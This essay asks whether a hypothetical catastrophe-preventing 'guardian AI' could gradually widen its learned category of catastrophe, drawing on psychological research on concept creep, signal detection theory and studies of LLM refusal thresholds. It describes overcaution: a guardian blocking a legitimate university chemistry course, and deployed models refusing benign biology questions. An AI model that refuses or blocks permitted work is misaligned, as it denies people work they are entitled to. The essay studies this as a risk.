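# Concept creep and whether an AI's learned category of catastrophe could widen

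## What concept creep is and why it is asked about AI

Concept creep is psychologists' term for the way people's concepts, such as trauma, bullying and abuse, gradually widen. Whether an AI's category of catastrophe could widen in a comparable way is an open question. Suppose a group of governments gives a powerful AI system one task, to stop catastrophes, and uses examples to teach it what a catastrophe is. In its first year, the system blocks several attempts to engineer a pandemic. Some years later, with its instructions unchanged, it also blocks a university chemistry course in which students handle toxic and flammable reagents. The course has real risks, but universities run courses like it every year.

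The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term in *Concept Creep* (2016), arguing that abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice had each come to cover far more than they once did. These concepts had expanded horizontally, to new kinds of case, and vertically, to milder cases of the same kind. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (2021), by Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, describes both kinds of expansion in the concept of bullying. In the 1970s the word meant intentional, repeated aggression among children, aimed at someone less powerful. It later expanded horizontally to adults in workplaces and to intimidation online, and vertically to acts that were not repeated or even intentional.

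The chemistry course would involve both, because teaching is a different kind of activity from building a pathogen, and the worst accident the course could plausibly produce is much smaller than a pandemic.

Haslam and colleagues call the effects of widening a concept ambivalent. A concept of abuse that includes neglect gets help to children whom the older concept left out, but a very broad concept of harm may trivialise severe cases and make people over-sensitive to minor ones. Widening can also help or harm in an AI. Most people would be glad if a system that learned from examples of engineered viruses later stopped an engineered fungus. The worry is that a concept could widen without anyone deciding that it should or noticing that it had.

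Writing about AI already uses the phrase "concept creep" in a different sense. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people's concept of AI "safety" has expanded beyond the damage to health, property and the environment that safety engineers traditionally dealt with to include systemic injustice, existential risk and mental wellbeing. Their claim is about how people talk, whereas the question about the chemistry course concerns a category inside a model.

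### Guardian AIs and learned categories

From here on, "guardian AI" means a hypothetical powerful AI whose only task is to prevent catastrophes. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel sketched a similar system, the "AI Nanny", in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, but it would also have other duties, such as helping to abolish disease.

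Such a system would need a way to tell catastrophes from everything else. A written rule ("any event that kills more than a million people") works well enough after the fact. But the system has to act beforehand, on things like an order for enzymes or a question about a reaction, and no one can list every way a catastrophe might start. Chemistry is especially difficult because the same answer can support legitimate research or harmful activity. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents a test of AI models built around this problem.

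So developers often teach by example. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how this works for ordinary safety classifiers, the programs that sort text into safe and unsafe. People first write a policy, then collect thousands of pieces of text and label each one according to it. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The classifier never receives the policy as input, so it has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. The result is a learned category, which is a class that a model has acquired from labelled examples or feedback rather than from a written rule.

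A model that has learned a category will classify every case, including cases unlike anything in its training set. Suppose all the labelled threats involved a laboratory and a toxic substance. Then "laboratory plus toxic substance" would fit the labels about as well as "could kill millions", and nothing in training would show which of the two the model had learned. Its classification of a chemistry course would show this, because the course involves a laboratory and toxic substances but could not kill millions.

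An alternative is to have the model read the rule. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy together with the text to be judged, and a developer can edit the policy without retraining the model. This helps, but the model still relies on learned categories. If a policy mentions "severe" harm, for example, the model has to interpret "severe". OpenAI also trained the internal tool on which these models build by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements, so the training still relied on examples. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the policy-reading models.

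### Threshold and sensitivity

The usual way to measure whether a category has widened comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for people deciding whether a faint signal is present. Each case gives the judge some amount of evidence, and the judge counts the case as a member of the category when the evidence passes a certain level, called the threshold.

In a hypothetical example, a guardian screens 1,000 orders for laboratory supplies, 100 of which belong to real plots. A real guardian would presumably encounter far fewer plots, but round numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow. The guardian blocks 80 of those 100 orders (hits), lets the other 20 through (misses), and blocks 45 of the 900 harmless orders (false alarms).

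Sensitivity is how well the judge tells the two classes apart, wherever the threshold happens to be. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to the question of when a language model should act, gives the standard formulas. With H for the hit rate, FA for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

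c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here d′ is sensitivity, the distance between the average evidence for real cases and for harmless ones, in units of their spread. The threshold is c, and a judge with a low c says "yes" readily. The guardian above has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, so d′ is about 2.5 and c is about 0.4.

If the threshold is lowered until c is −0.4 and sensitivity stays the same, the guardian catches 95 of the 100 plots but blocks 180 harmless orders, up from 45. Catching 95 plots with only 45 false alarms would take a more sensitive guardian, with a d′ of about 3.3. Unless sensitivity is perfect, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

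In current language models, the threshold for refusing a request is much easier to move than sensitivity, the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) reports an experiment in which 13 models received the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a user's message. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. The threshold, measured as c, is lower when a model refuses more readily. It averaged 0.30 under prompts that urged refusal and 0.55 under prompts that urged answering, and the difference had the same direction in all 13 models. The type of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in threshold that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% for sensitivity.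 More explicit prompts made the models readier to refuse without reliably making them better at telling safe from unsafe. The three most advanced models responded to only 28 to 30 requests each, so the findings depend mostly on the other ten. The experiment also moved the threshold by changing the instructions, so it doesn't show that a threshold would move by itself over years.

Vertical expansion is close to a falling threshold, and *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* (Xiao, Baes and colleagues, 2023) defines it partly in those words. For example, the threshold for bullying dropped when the behaviour no longer had to be repeated. A guardian has two thresholds that could move separately. One is how bad an outcome has to be to count as a catastrophe, and the other is how strong the evidence has to be that a bad outcome is coming. If a guardian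 blocked the chemistry course, the students would not be able to tell whether it now classes a laboratory fire as a catastrophe or now acts on a one-in-a-million chance that a student is planning a mass poisoning.

### Four things that look like widening

Suppose the guardian's operators check its records after five years and find that it now blocks 275 of every thousand orders, up from 125. The table gives three histories, with invented counts, that all end at 275.

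| What happened | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Harmless orders let through | Total blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 125 |
| The threshold fell | 95 | 5 | 180 | 720 | 275 |
| The category took in a new kind of case | 80 | 20 | 195 | 705 | 275 |
| The world changed, with more real plots | 240 | 60 | 35 | 665 | 275 |

When the threshold falls, hits and false alarms both rise, and most of the extra false alarms are cases that were already near the threshold. If the category instead expands to include a new kind of case, such as those from teaching laboratories, all 150 extra false alarms are cases of that kind, and the guardian's other verdicts don't change. Measured against the original labels, the guardian then appears worse at distinguishing catastrophic cases from others, with d′ down from 2.5 to about 1.6.

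In the last row, the guardian hasn't changed. It still catches 80% of plots and blocks 5% of harmless orders, but 300 of the thousand orders now belong to plots. Mental health researchers face the same ambiguity. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* points out that worsening figures may partly reflect a growing tendency to interpret experiences as illness, and not only more illness.

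The remaining possibility is that the category was too wide from the start. It needs no row because nothing changes, with 275 blocks in both the first year and the fifth. An observer who first sees the banned chemistry course in the fifth year could easily mistake this for creep.

That fault is over-breadth, a category that is too wide at one time. Drift is a change in the category over time, and only the falling threshold and the new kind of case are drift. Over-breadth is easy to find in deployed systems. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 runs behind classifiers that check every request. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology that could serve an attack. The blocked category had been too wide, and Anthropic writes that it is still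 working to reduce false positives.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), by a researcher who writes about microbial genomics, reports that one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models refused test questions about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomics of dangerous viruses. Opus 5.5 later declined a question about preparing clinical samples that Opus 5 had answered. A user cannot tell from the outside whether a threshold changed, a new category appeared or the results simply vary from one attempt to the next.

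An operator can do better by keeping a fixed set of old cases and having the guardian judge them again at intervals. If its verdicts hold while the number of blocks rises, the more likely explanation is that the world has changed. But the test can't cover kinds of cases that didn't exist when the set was made. No set from the 1970s could contain online bullying, yet Haslam and colleagues count its inclusion in the concept of bullying as horizontal expansion. Fearnley and Habli trace part of the creep of "safety" to new technology that brought new harms, such as deepfakes. The old labels don't settle whether the original labellers would have included a new kind of case, so someone has to decide.

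### Why drift would matter

Many arguments that a guardian AI would exceed its mandate assume an agent that consistently maximises a goal and therefore seizes whatever power the goal requires. Replies also tend to focus on the agent's goals. Goertzel, for example, gives his AI Nanny explicit goals and answers the fear that it would abandon them by asking what could make it do so. Concept creep is a different problem, because the goal "prevent catastrophes" could stay the same while the system counted more things as catastrophes. This could happen even in a simple classifier that makes no plans and doesn't seek power. Goertzel does recognise a related problem, that the system might come to interpret a loosely stated goal in a way its makers didn't intend, and he calls it tough and without a perfect solution.

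How much harm drift would do depends on what the category controls. An over-cautious chatbot wastes some of a student's time, while a guardian with Goertzel's robots could close the laboratory.

The category might widen in three proposed ways. The first is repeated use. As the guardian judges case after case, real threats become rare, perhaps because it does its job well, and it begins to count milder cases. The second is retraining, in which each new version learns partly from labels that earlier versions produced, so small errors could add up. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal propose a broader idea of this type, the "Alignment Drift Hypothesis", under which an AI system that starts out aligned will generally drift into misalignment after enough successive modifications, even if each one selects for apparent alignment. They don't think the hypothesis always holds. The third is feedback. If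 the people who rate the guardian punish a miss far more heavily than a false alarm, training will lower its threshold.

The idea that any of this resembles what happens in people is a hypothesis. Concept creep in Haslam's sense happens across a whole society over decades, through research, politics and everyday talk, and a model has no obvious counterpart to most of that. No known study has tracked an AI's category of catastrophe over time, so the evidence comes from related subjects: experiments on human judgement, the labelling of toxic comments, and the refusals of chat models.

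## How people's concepts of harm and threat have widened

In *Concept Creep*, Haslam began his case by comparing what psychologists meant by each of six concepts when they first studied it with what they meant some decades later. The social psychologist Haidt (2016) reprinted long extracts from the paper, with critical comments, in *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus*. The table summarizes the changes in meaning.

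| Concept | Earlier meaning | What later definitions added |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse | Adults harming children physically or sexually | Emotional abuse, abuse between adult partners, neglect |
| Bullying | Children repeatedly and deliberately attacking a weaker child | Workplaces and the internet; single or unintended acts; acts against equals or superiors |
| Trauma | Physical injury | Psychological injury; less extreme events; events that happened to someone else |
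| Mental disorder | Seven groups of conditions in 1952 | Insomnia, eating problems, extreme shyness; milder variants of known disorders |
| Addiction | Bodily dependence on a drug | Gambling and internet use; "soft" addictions that cost a little time or money |
| Prejudice | Open hostility towards a group | More kinds of target group; unease, unconscious associations, ambiguous slights |

Several of the newer definitions count failures to act, such as neglect, as well as actions. Several also rely more on the judgment of the person affected. Dan Olweus, who founded research on bullying in the 1970s, originally required a power imbalance between bully and victim. By 2013 he was arguing that the targeted student should have the final say on whether there was one. A definition like that has no fixed threshold, because two students could report the same shove differently.

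### Trauma in the diagnostic manuals

The concept of trauma has the clearest written record, because American psychiatrists publish their definitions in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). *The Creeping Concept of Trauma* (Haslam and McGrath, 2020) traces the word through successive editions. In the first, published in 1952, "trauma" and related words appear 76 times, almost always in reference to head injuries.

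DSM-III (1980) introduced post-traumatic stress disorder, and with it a psychological meaning of "trauma". A traumatic event had to be "outside the range of usual human experience", like rape, combat or a natural disaster. Bereavement, chronic illness and marital conflict did not qualify, and the patient had to have gone through the event in person. Revisions in 1987 and 1994 gave more weight to how distressed the person was and less to how extreme the event had been. The 1987 revision also counted events that happened to friends or relatives, and DSM-IV (1994) added events that happened to strangers. DSM-5 (2013) removed that last addition, so the definition has narrowed at least once.

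The concept of trauma expanded horizontally when it came to include injuries to the mind as well as the head, and vertically when the event no longer had to be extraordinary. The vertical expansion greatly increased the number of people counted as trauma survivors. A 2001 study estimated that 89.6% of Americans had survived a trauma under the definition then in force. *The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology* (Baes, Vylomova and colleagues, 2023) reports that using the DSM-IV standard instead of the DSM-III one raised estimates of exposure to trauma by 22%. This increase comes from the change in definition rather than from the world becoming more dangerous.

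The changes to the manual were also deliberate. Haslam and McGrath accept that the people who revised it had good reasons, including evidence about which events tend to produce symptoms. Everyday speech has gone further than the manual without any committee's approval, and people now describe graduate school or an overheard sexist remark as traumatic. This everyday usage is the closest human counterpart to the worry that a guardian AI's category of catastrophe might widen without anyone deciding that it should.

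The evidence on mental disorder as a whole fits the theory less well. Haslam and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that pooled studies in which researchers had diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the DSM. It found no general loosening of criteria between DSM-III and DSM-5. Some diagnoses, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, clearly did expand. But psychiatry may have expanded more by adding new disorders than by lowering the threshold for old ones.

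### Measuring breadth and severity

A researcher who collects definitions one at a time can pick those that support the argument, so Haslam's group turned to large collections of text. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) proposes tracking a word along three dimensions: the pleasantness of the words around it (sentiment), the variety of contexts it appears in (breadth), and the emotional strength of those contexts (intensity). Rising breadth corresponds to horizontal expansion and falling intensity to vertical expansion.

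To measure breadth, they took up to 50 sentences containing the word from each five-year period. A language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings got similar lists. They then compared every pair of sentences:

breadth = average over all pairs of [1 − cos(sᵢ, sⱼ)]

Here sᵢ is the list for sentence i, and the cosine is close to 1 when two sentences mean nearly the same thing. Breadth would be low if every sentence about addiction concerned heroin, and higher if some concerned gambling and others smartphones. The team repeated the sampling ten times to reduce noise.

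They applied the method to uses of "mental health" and "mental illness" from 1970 to 2016, in almost 800,000 abstracts from psychology journals and about 500 million words of American books, newspapers, magazines, speech and television. They added "perception" as a neutral comparison. The table gives the trend for each term, from −1 (a perfectly steady fall) through 0 (no trend) to +1 (a perfectly steady rise). Intensity means how emotionally arousing volunteers had rated the words near each term.

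| Term | Breadth, psychology | Breadth, general texts | Intensity, psychology | Intensity, general texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | +0.90 | −0.67 | +0.82 | +0.49 |
| Mental illness | +0.83 | −0.01 | +0.38 | +0.15 |
| Perception (comparison) | +0.83 | +0.84 | +0.59 | +0.29 |

Baes and colleagues interpret the rising breadth in psychology as support for horizontal creep. But "perception", which is not a harm, broadened just as steadily as "mental illness". Psychologists may have come to write about a wider range of things, which would broaden most of their vocabulary. Baes and colleagues recommend that future work subtract this kind of background change. In the general texts, "mental health" narrowed, although that trend is based on only five points in time.

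An earlier study of psychology abstracts, which Haslam and McGrath summarise, is more persuasive because it identifies the new contexts. "Addiction" became linked to "gaming", "internet" and "smartphone", and "bullying" to "workplace". Haslam had found the same extensions in the definitions. So for these two concepts and for trauma, the evidence of horizontal expansion within psychology is fairly good.

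Vertical expansion needs a different measure, because a word can appear in more varied contexts without applying to anything milder. To study trauma, Baes, Vylomova and colleagues collected the five words on either side of each use of "trauma" and looked up volunteers' ratings of how unpleasant and how arousing those words were. The sum of the two ratings is a nearby word's severity. "Murder" scores 13.76 and "calm" scores 3.78. The severity of "trauma" is the average score of the words near it, so it falls if "trauma" increasingly appears near milder words.

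In psychology abstracts, severity fell only slightly between 1974 and 2017. The year explained about 7% of the variation in severity, or 12% when the researchers counted only nouns. Xiao and colleagues expected the severity of "anxiety" and "depression" to fall too, but found that it rose for both words, in psychology abstracts and in general American texts.

The likely reason is that clinical words, which people rate as unpleasant, became more common nearby. In the psychology abstracts, "symptom" became more common near both words, and "disorder" near "anxiety". This is a weakness in the measure, because a word's measured severity could rise even as the word spread to milder cases. A sentence about mild symptoms of an anxiety disorder may well score as more severe than one about a student dreading an exam, even if the student feels worse.

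A group outside Haslam's tried to replicate these results in 4.7 million *New York Times* articles from 1970 to 2023. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* reports that severity rose for "depression" but showed no significant trend for "anxiety" or "trauma". "Trauma" appeared only 1,559 times, so the study could have missed a small decline. The rise for "depression" disappeared once the researchers allowed for the growing share of articles about mental health. They also found that "worry" became more severe, while an earlier study had found that it became less severe. They suggest that differences between text collections may be larger than the trends they were trying to detect.

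Two studies from 2026 add limited evidence. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* compares word meanings in the 1910s and the 2000s and ranks "abuse", "addiction", "harassment" and "trauma" fairly high for change in a negative direction. However, about 75% of all the words studied moved that way, and a word can become more negative without becoming broader. *Semantic Shifts of Psychological Concepts in Scientific and Popular Media Discourse* finds that popular science writing in Russian blurs distinctions that scientific writing keeps, so that psychological terms become parts of personal stories. That fits the idea that the meanings of these terms loosen when people outside the profession use them, but the study compares types of text rather than time periods.

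### Why the concepts widened

Haslam's main explanation is that Western societies became more sensitive to harm. Haslam and McGrath cite a count of moral vocabulary in books published between 1900 and 2007, in which words about care, damage and suffering gradually became less common for most of the century, then rose steeply from about 1980. Harm-related concepts broadened fastest at around the same time. This timing is weak evidence of a cause, since people might also talk more about harm because they have come to see more things as harmful. Sherwood (2025), in *The Shifting Landscape of Harm*, ran an experiment to see whether raising people's empathy would lead them to support broader concepts. Overall, the manipulation affected only their concept of prejudice, although people who were already empathetic responded to it more.

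A concept may also spread because it is popular. Once researchers have successfully studied bullying in schools, others naturally try the idea in offices. This explanation has been tested most directly in texts. Use of "trauma" tripled in English-language books between 1970 and 2000, and in psychology abstracts it was almost 25 times as common in 2018 as in the 1970s. Baes, Vylomova and colleagues found that increases in its use tended to come before declines in its severity, even after they allowed for the year and for earlier severity. This order makes popularity a plausible cause, but a third factor, such as a change in what psychologists could get funding to study, could have first made the word common and then changed its contexts.

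Concepts may also widen because some people have an interest in broadening them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls campaigners who set out to stigmatise previously tolerated behaviour "opprobrium entrepreneurs". In psychiatry, critics say drug companies, insurers, professional bodies and patients' organisations have such an interest. These groups probably have some effect, but the evidence consists of particular episodes, and the text studies don't measure how much campaigners or professions contributed to the widening.

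Finally, concepts may widen because real harms become rarer. As fewer Americans endorsed openly racist statements in the later 20th century, psychologists broadened their concept of prejudice to include subtler forms. Haslam contrasts his cases with a 1993 argument by the US senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who thought that Americans had responded to rising crime by treating more deviant behaviour as normal. Both accounts suggest that people judge a case partly by comparing it with the other cases around them. It is hard to test this with historical evidence, because sensitivity, professional interests and the amount of harm all changed at once, but laboratory experiments can make clear cases rare while keeping the other factors constant. Of the proposed causes, this one is the most relevant to a guardian AI, because a guardian AI that worked would make catastrophes rarer.

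### Who holds broad concepts

People living at the same time also differ in how broad their concepts are. McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, wrote 66 short descriptions of possible cases of bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma, and used the best of them to build a questionnaire. Someone who accepts more of the borderline cases as examples of a concept has a broader concept. They tested the questionnaire in three studies with a total of about 1,000 people.

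People who hold a broad concept of bullying tend to hold broad concepts of trauma and prejudice too. Haslam and colleagues report that a general tendency to define concepts broadly does not explain this pattern. Broad concepts of harm are more common among women, political liberals, empathetic people and people prone to negative emotions. Age makes no difference, despite the popular idea that young people are unusually sensitive.

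In a study of workplace sexism, people with broader concepts of sexism and sexual harassment were also more likely to think that the woman deserved compensation and the men deserved punishment.

The link with liberal politics may partly reflect which concepts psychologists chose to study. In *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?*, Harper, Purser and Baguley (2022) asked about categories that matter more to conservatives. They found that people on the right held broader concepts of sexual deviance, terrorism and personal responsibility, with some exceptions. Terrorism is the closest of these to a guardian's category of catastrophe. If training examples of threats came mostly from people who shared one political outlook, the model could learn a category that was too broad in some places and too narrow in others before any drift began. The surveys compare people at one time, so they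 are evidence about that starting point and not about how concepts change over time.

### Threats to security

Scholars of international relations have argued about a similar widening in the concept of a security threat. During the Cold War the term mostly meant military attack. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde extended the study of security to political, economic, societal and environmental threats. They also described how an issue such as migration becomes a security matter, a process they called securitization. A leader or other speaker presents the issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, and if the audience accepts this, the speaker can justify emergency measures that normal politics would not allow. This can happen whether or not the issue really threatens anyone's survival. Wæver thought it usually better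 to return issues to normal politics, while Stephen Walt had objected in 1991 that a concept broad enough to include pollution and recessions would leave the field with no coherent subject. An audience can refuse to treat an issue as a security threat, but a guardian AI with standing permission to stop catastrophes would already have its emergency powers, and could use them against anything that entered its category of catastrophe without anyone having to agree.

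### Whether widening is good or bad

The argument over concept creep soon became political, and McBain (2022), in *How “trauma” became a front in the culture war*, reports that Haslam had not expected to be at the center of it. McGrath and Haslam describe two rival accounts. One, more common on the left, is that societies are noticing harms they used to tolerate. The other, more common on the right, is that societies are becoming fragile and teaching people to see themselves as victims.

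Critics' concerns are partly about fairness. Haidt objects that under the newest definitions a person can count as a bully while trying to help, because only the other person's feelings matter. Broad anti-bullying laws in some US states could also oblige schools to investigate everything from playground teasing to serious assault. In mental health, critics fear that doctors will treat ordinary sadness and worry as illness, exposing people who don't need treatment to side effects and leaving less care for those who do. Haslam and McGrath add that explaining one's life through trauma may encourage helplessness, since it points to a lasting cause outside the person's control.

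Defenders of the broader concepts can point to people whom the narrower ones failed, such as neglected children. Counting severe gambling as an addiction made treatment possible. Haslam and colleagues also report that people with broader concepts of mental illness have more favourable attitudes to seeking help, though critics could argue that this leads to over-treatment. Haslam does not call for a return to narrow concepts, and he writes that each extension of the concept of prejudice was arguably well justified.

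Dakin, McGrath and colleagues (2023) tested the worry that broadening concepts of harm trivialises them. In *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*, they report five studies with 1,819 Americans, who learned about workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment from severe, typical examples, from marginal ones, or from a mixture. The broadened concepts seemed less serious to participants. Xiao and colleagues summarise the result for trauma by saying that people judged trauma to be less severe and less important to society.

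That isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who has mostly seen marginal cases of bullying is right to think that the average case is mild. But victims of severe bullying are harmed if they then get less attention because their cases have the same name.

The *New York Times* study raises the opposite possibility. The names of specific mental disorders took on less severe meanings on average, while general terms such as "mental illness" did not. The researchers suggest that people think of a category through its typical members, just as they picture dogs with four legs even though a three-legged dog is still a dog. A mild condition added to the category would then seem as serious as the severe ones, and people who have it might feel worse off than they are. The experiments and the newspaper data don't really conflict, because Dakin and colleagues changed which examples people had just seen,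 whereas newspaper readers may have formed their picture of mental illness years before.

For an AI guardian, the more dangerous error would be treating mild cases as seriously as severe ones. If it responds to a catastrophe by shutting down the cause, it would also shut down a chemistry course once its category had widened to include one. Someone who favors a broad category could still object, because deciding whether a case belongs in a category is separate from deciding how strongly to respond to it. A law can, for example, define both shoplifting and armed robbery as theft and punish them very differently.

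### Whole societies and single judges

The definitions and text collections show that psychologists now apply several harm-related words to more kinds of case than they did in the 1970s. They give much less support for a general spread to milder cases. Because this evidence describes populations, it doesn't show that any one person's concept has widened. An average can also move when the mix of people changes.

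A word can come to be used more broadly overall even if no individual writer changes how they use it. Suppose 80 out of 100 writers use "trauma" narrowly and apply it to 20% of borderline cases, while the other 20 use it broadly and apply it to 60%. Together they apply it to 28%. If broad users later make up half of the writers, the figure rises to 40%. Something similar seems to have happened with the names of disorders in the *New York Times*. Their average severity fell, yet of the 19 names common enough to analyse separately, 18 stayed level and one rose. One explanation is that the list had come to include newer and milder disorders.

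Surveys measure individuals' concepts more directly, but each person answers only once, so the answers can't show directly whether anyone's concepts have changed. Older people don't hold narrower concepts than younger people, although they should if people kept the concepts they learned when young. Some older people may therefore have widened their concepts as adults, but other differences between the generations could be hiding an age gap.

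A guardian AI's category of catastrophe could widen across a series of retrained versions, which is a little like a population in which newcomers replace older members. It could also widen within a single fixed model that judges one case after another, which is more like one person. To find out whether one person's category shifts, a researcher has to give that person a long run of cases and control their severity.

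## How people's judgements shift when real cases become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, ran this kind of test with coloured dots. In their first study, 21 Harvard students judged 1,000 dots each. Each dot appeared for half a second, and the student then pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". The shades ran from very purple to very blue, and the researchers divided them into a purple half and a blue half.

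One group saw equal numbers of dots from the two halves throughout. For the other group, dots from the blue half made up 50% of the first 200, then 40%, 28% and 16% of the next three sets of 50, and 6% of the last 650. The students knew that some stretches might have many blue dots and others only a few, but they got no feedback on their answers.

The researchers compared each group's first 200 answers with its last 200. Students who saw steady numbers judged each shade the same way early and late. The others came to call shades near the middle of the scale "blue" that they had earlier called "not blue." Levari and colleagues concluded that people widen a category when its clear instances become rare, and named this prevalence-induced concept change. Prevalence is the share of cases that really belong to a category.

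### Warnings, instructions and payment

The team ran seven studies with a total of 342 students, all from Harvard.

| Study | Students | Cases each | What the researchers changed | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1,000 dots | Blue half fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 2 | 39 | 1,000 dots | Told students that blue dots would become rarer | Widened |
| 3 | 91 | 800 dots | Asked some students to be consistent, and offered some of those a bonus | Widened |
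| 4 | 37 | 800 dots | Made the fall sudden for some students | Widened |
| 5 | 22 | 1,000 dots | Blue half rose from 6% to 50% | Narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | 800 faces | Threatening half fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 7 | 84 | 240 research proposals | Unethical third fell to about 4% | Widened |

One possible explanation for the first result is that students expected a steady supply of blue dots and called purple ones blue to maintain it. The warning in Study 2 should have prevented that, but students still widened their category of blue.

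Study 3 tested whether people could resist the shift if they tried. Blue dots became rarer for three groups. The first got no special instruction. The researchers asked the second to give the same answer whenever a shade came up again. They gave the third the same instruction and promised $10 to each of the five most consistent people in the study. They used a statistical model to estimate how differently each group's answers changed over the session, compared with a group that saw steady numbers of blue dots. The estimates, where zero would mean no difference, were 22.0 with no instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone, and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus.

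Asking people to be consistent didn't help, and the shift was larger in that group. The bonus reduced the estimated shift by about 30% compared with no instruction, which was statistically reliable but left most of the effect in place. These estimates come from a model of the odds of answering "blue", so the 30% doesn't mean that the boundary between the colours moved 30% less. The bonus was small and only five people could win it, so a professional with more at stake might do better.

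In Study 4, the estimate was almost the same whether blue dots became rare suddenly (15.3) or gradually (15.9), so people's judgements can shift without a slow, unnoticeable change. In Study 5, students became less ready to say "blue" as blue dots became common, so the category can evidently narrow as well as widen.

### Threatening faces and unethical research

Study 6 came closer to a guardian AI's job, because the students had to decide whether a person was a threat. The researchers took computer-generated faces that earlier volunteers had rated as most and least threatening, and blended them into a series of 60. When the threatening faces became rare, students began to class faces as threats even if they had judged them harmless earlier in the session.

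In Study 7, students played members of an ethics board, which decides whether researchers may run a study on people. A separate group of more than 350 Americans had already rated the proposals, and the team used those ratings to sort them into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Each proposal stayed on the screen until the student answered, so the effect doesn't depend on brief glimpses or on colour vision.

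Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, applied the same design to one of the concepts Haslam had studied. They asked 138 German students whether each of 240 short descriptions of behaviour was part of a mental illness. When descriptions of severe symptoms became rare, students were more likely to say yes, especially to ambiguous descriptions such as a person who withdraws and has few social contacts. The effect was small (p = 0.02). The researchers calculated that a study of this size would detect such an effect only about 65% of the time, and called for a larger replication. Jones, Levari and colleagues (2023) report that exposure to descriptions of traumatic events narrows a person's concept of trauma, so the reverse may happen too.

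Widening a category is sometimes reasonable. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper who wants the best banana available should become less fussy about ripeness when yellow ones run out. But a police officer is supposed to apply a fixed standard, and shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. A guardian AI's category of catastrophe is more like the officer's category of assault.

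Each dot, face and proposal had a position on a scale but no correct answer, so Levari and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity and threshold in the usual way. Their results show that people became inconsistent with their own earlier answers, but not that the later answers were worse.

### Judging each case against the others

One explanation is that people don't compare a dot with a stored standard of blueness, but with the other dots they have been seeing. Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965, gives this idea a precise form. It combines two comparisons. The first is where the dot lies between the most purple and the bluest dots seen (its range value, R). The second is what share of the dots seen were less blue than this one (its frequency value, F). If both count equally, then

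judged blueness = ½R + ½F

Suppose shades run from 0 (most purple) to 1 (bluest), the dots are spread evenly within each half of the scale, and a person says "blue" when judged blueness exceeds 0.5. When half the dots come from the blue half, a dot at position 0.40 has a range value of 0.40. It is also bluer than 40% of the dots, so its frequency value is 0.40. Its judged blueness is therefore 0.40, and the person says "not blue". The boundary between the two answers is at 0.50.

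If the blue half then falls to 6% of the dots, the other 94% are packed between 0 and 0.50. The dot at 0.40 still has a range value of 0.40, because a few very blue dots still appear. But it is now bluer than four-fifths of the purple half, or about 75% of all the dots. Its judged blueness rises to about 0.58, and the person says "blue".

To find the new boundary, take a dot at position x in the purple half. Its range value is x and its frequency value is 0.94 × x/0.5, or 1.88x, so

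judged blueness = ½x + ½(1.88x) = 1.44x

This equals 0.5 when x is about 0.35. The boundary has moved from 0.50 to 0.35, although the person still follows the same rule.

The size of the shift depends on how many earlier dots people compare each new dot with. If all 1,000 dots in Study 1 counted equally, about 18% would have come from the blue half, and the boundary would move only to about 0.38. The boundary should move further for a person who mainly remembers recent dots.

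The theory also offers a reason why instructions failed, since a person can sincerely try to apply the same standard and still see each dot in relation to the others. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, count this as one of the theory's strengths. But the bonus in Study 3 reduced the adjustment, so it probably isn't entirely automatic and depends partly on attention or effort.

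Levari tested the explanation in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022). If a shade looks bluer because its rank has risen, extending the blue end of the range should make it look less blue. According to Albrecht and Spektor, extending the range of the category that was becoming rare reduced or removed the widening.

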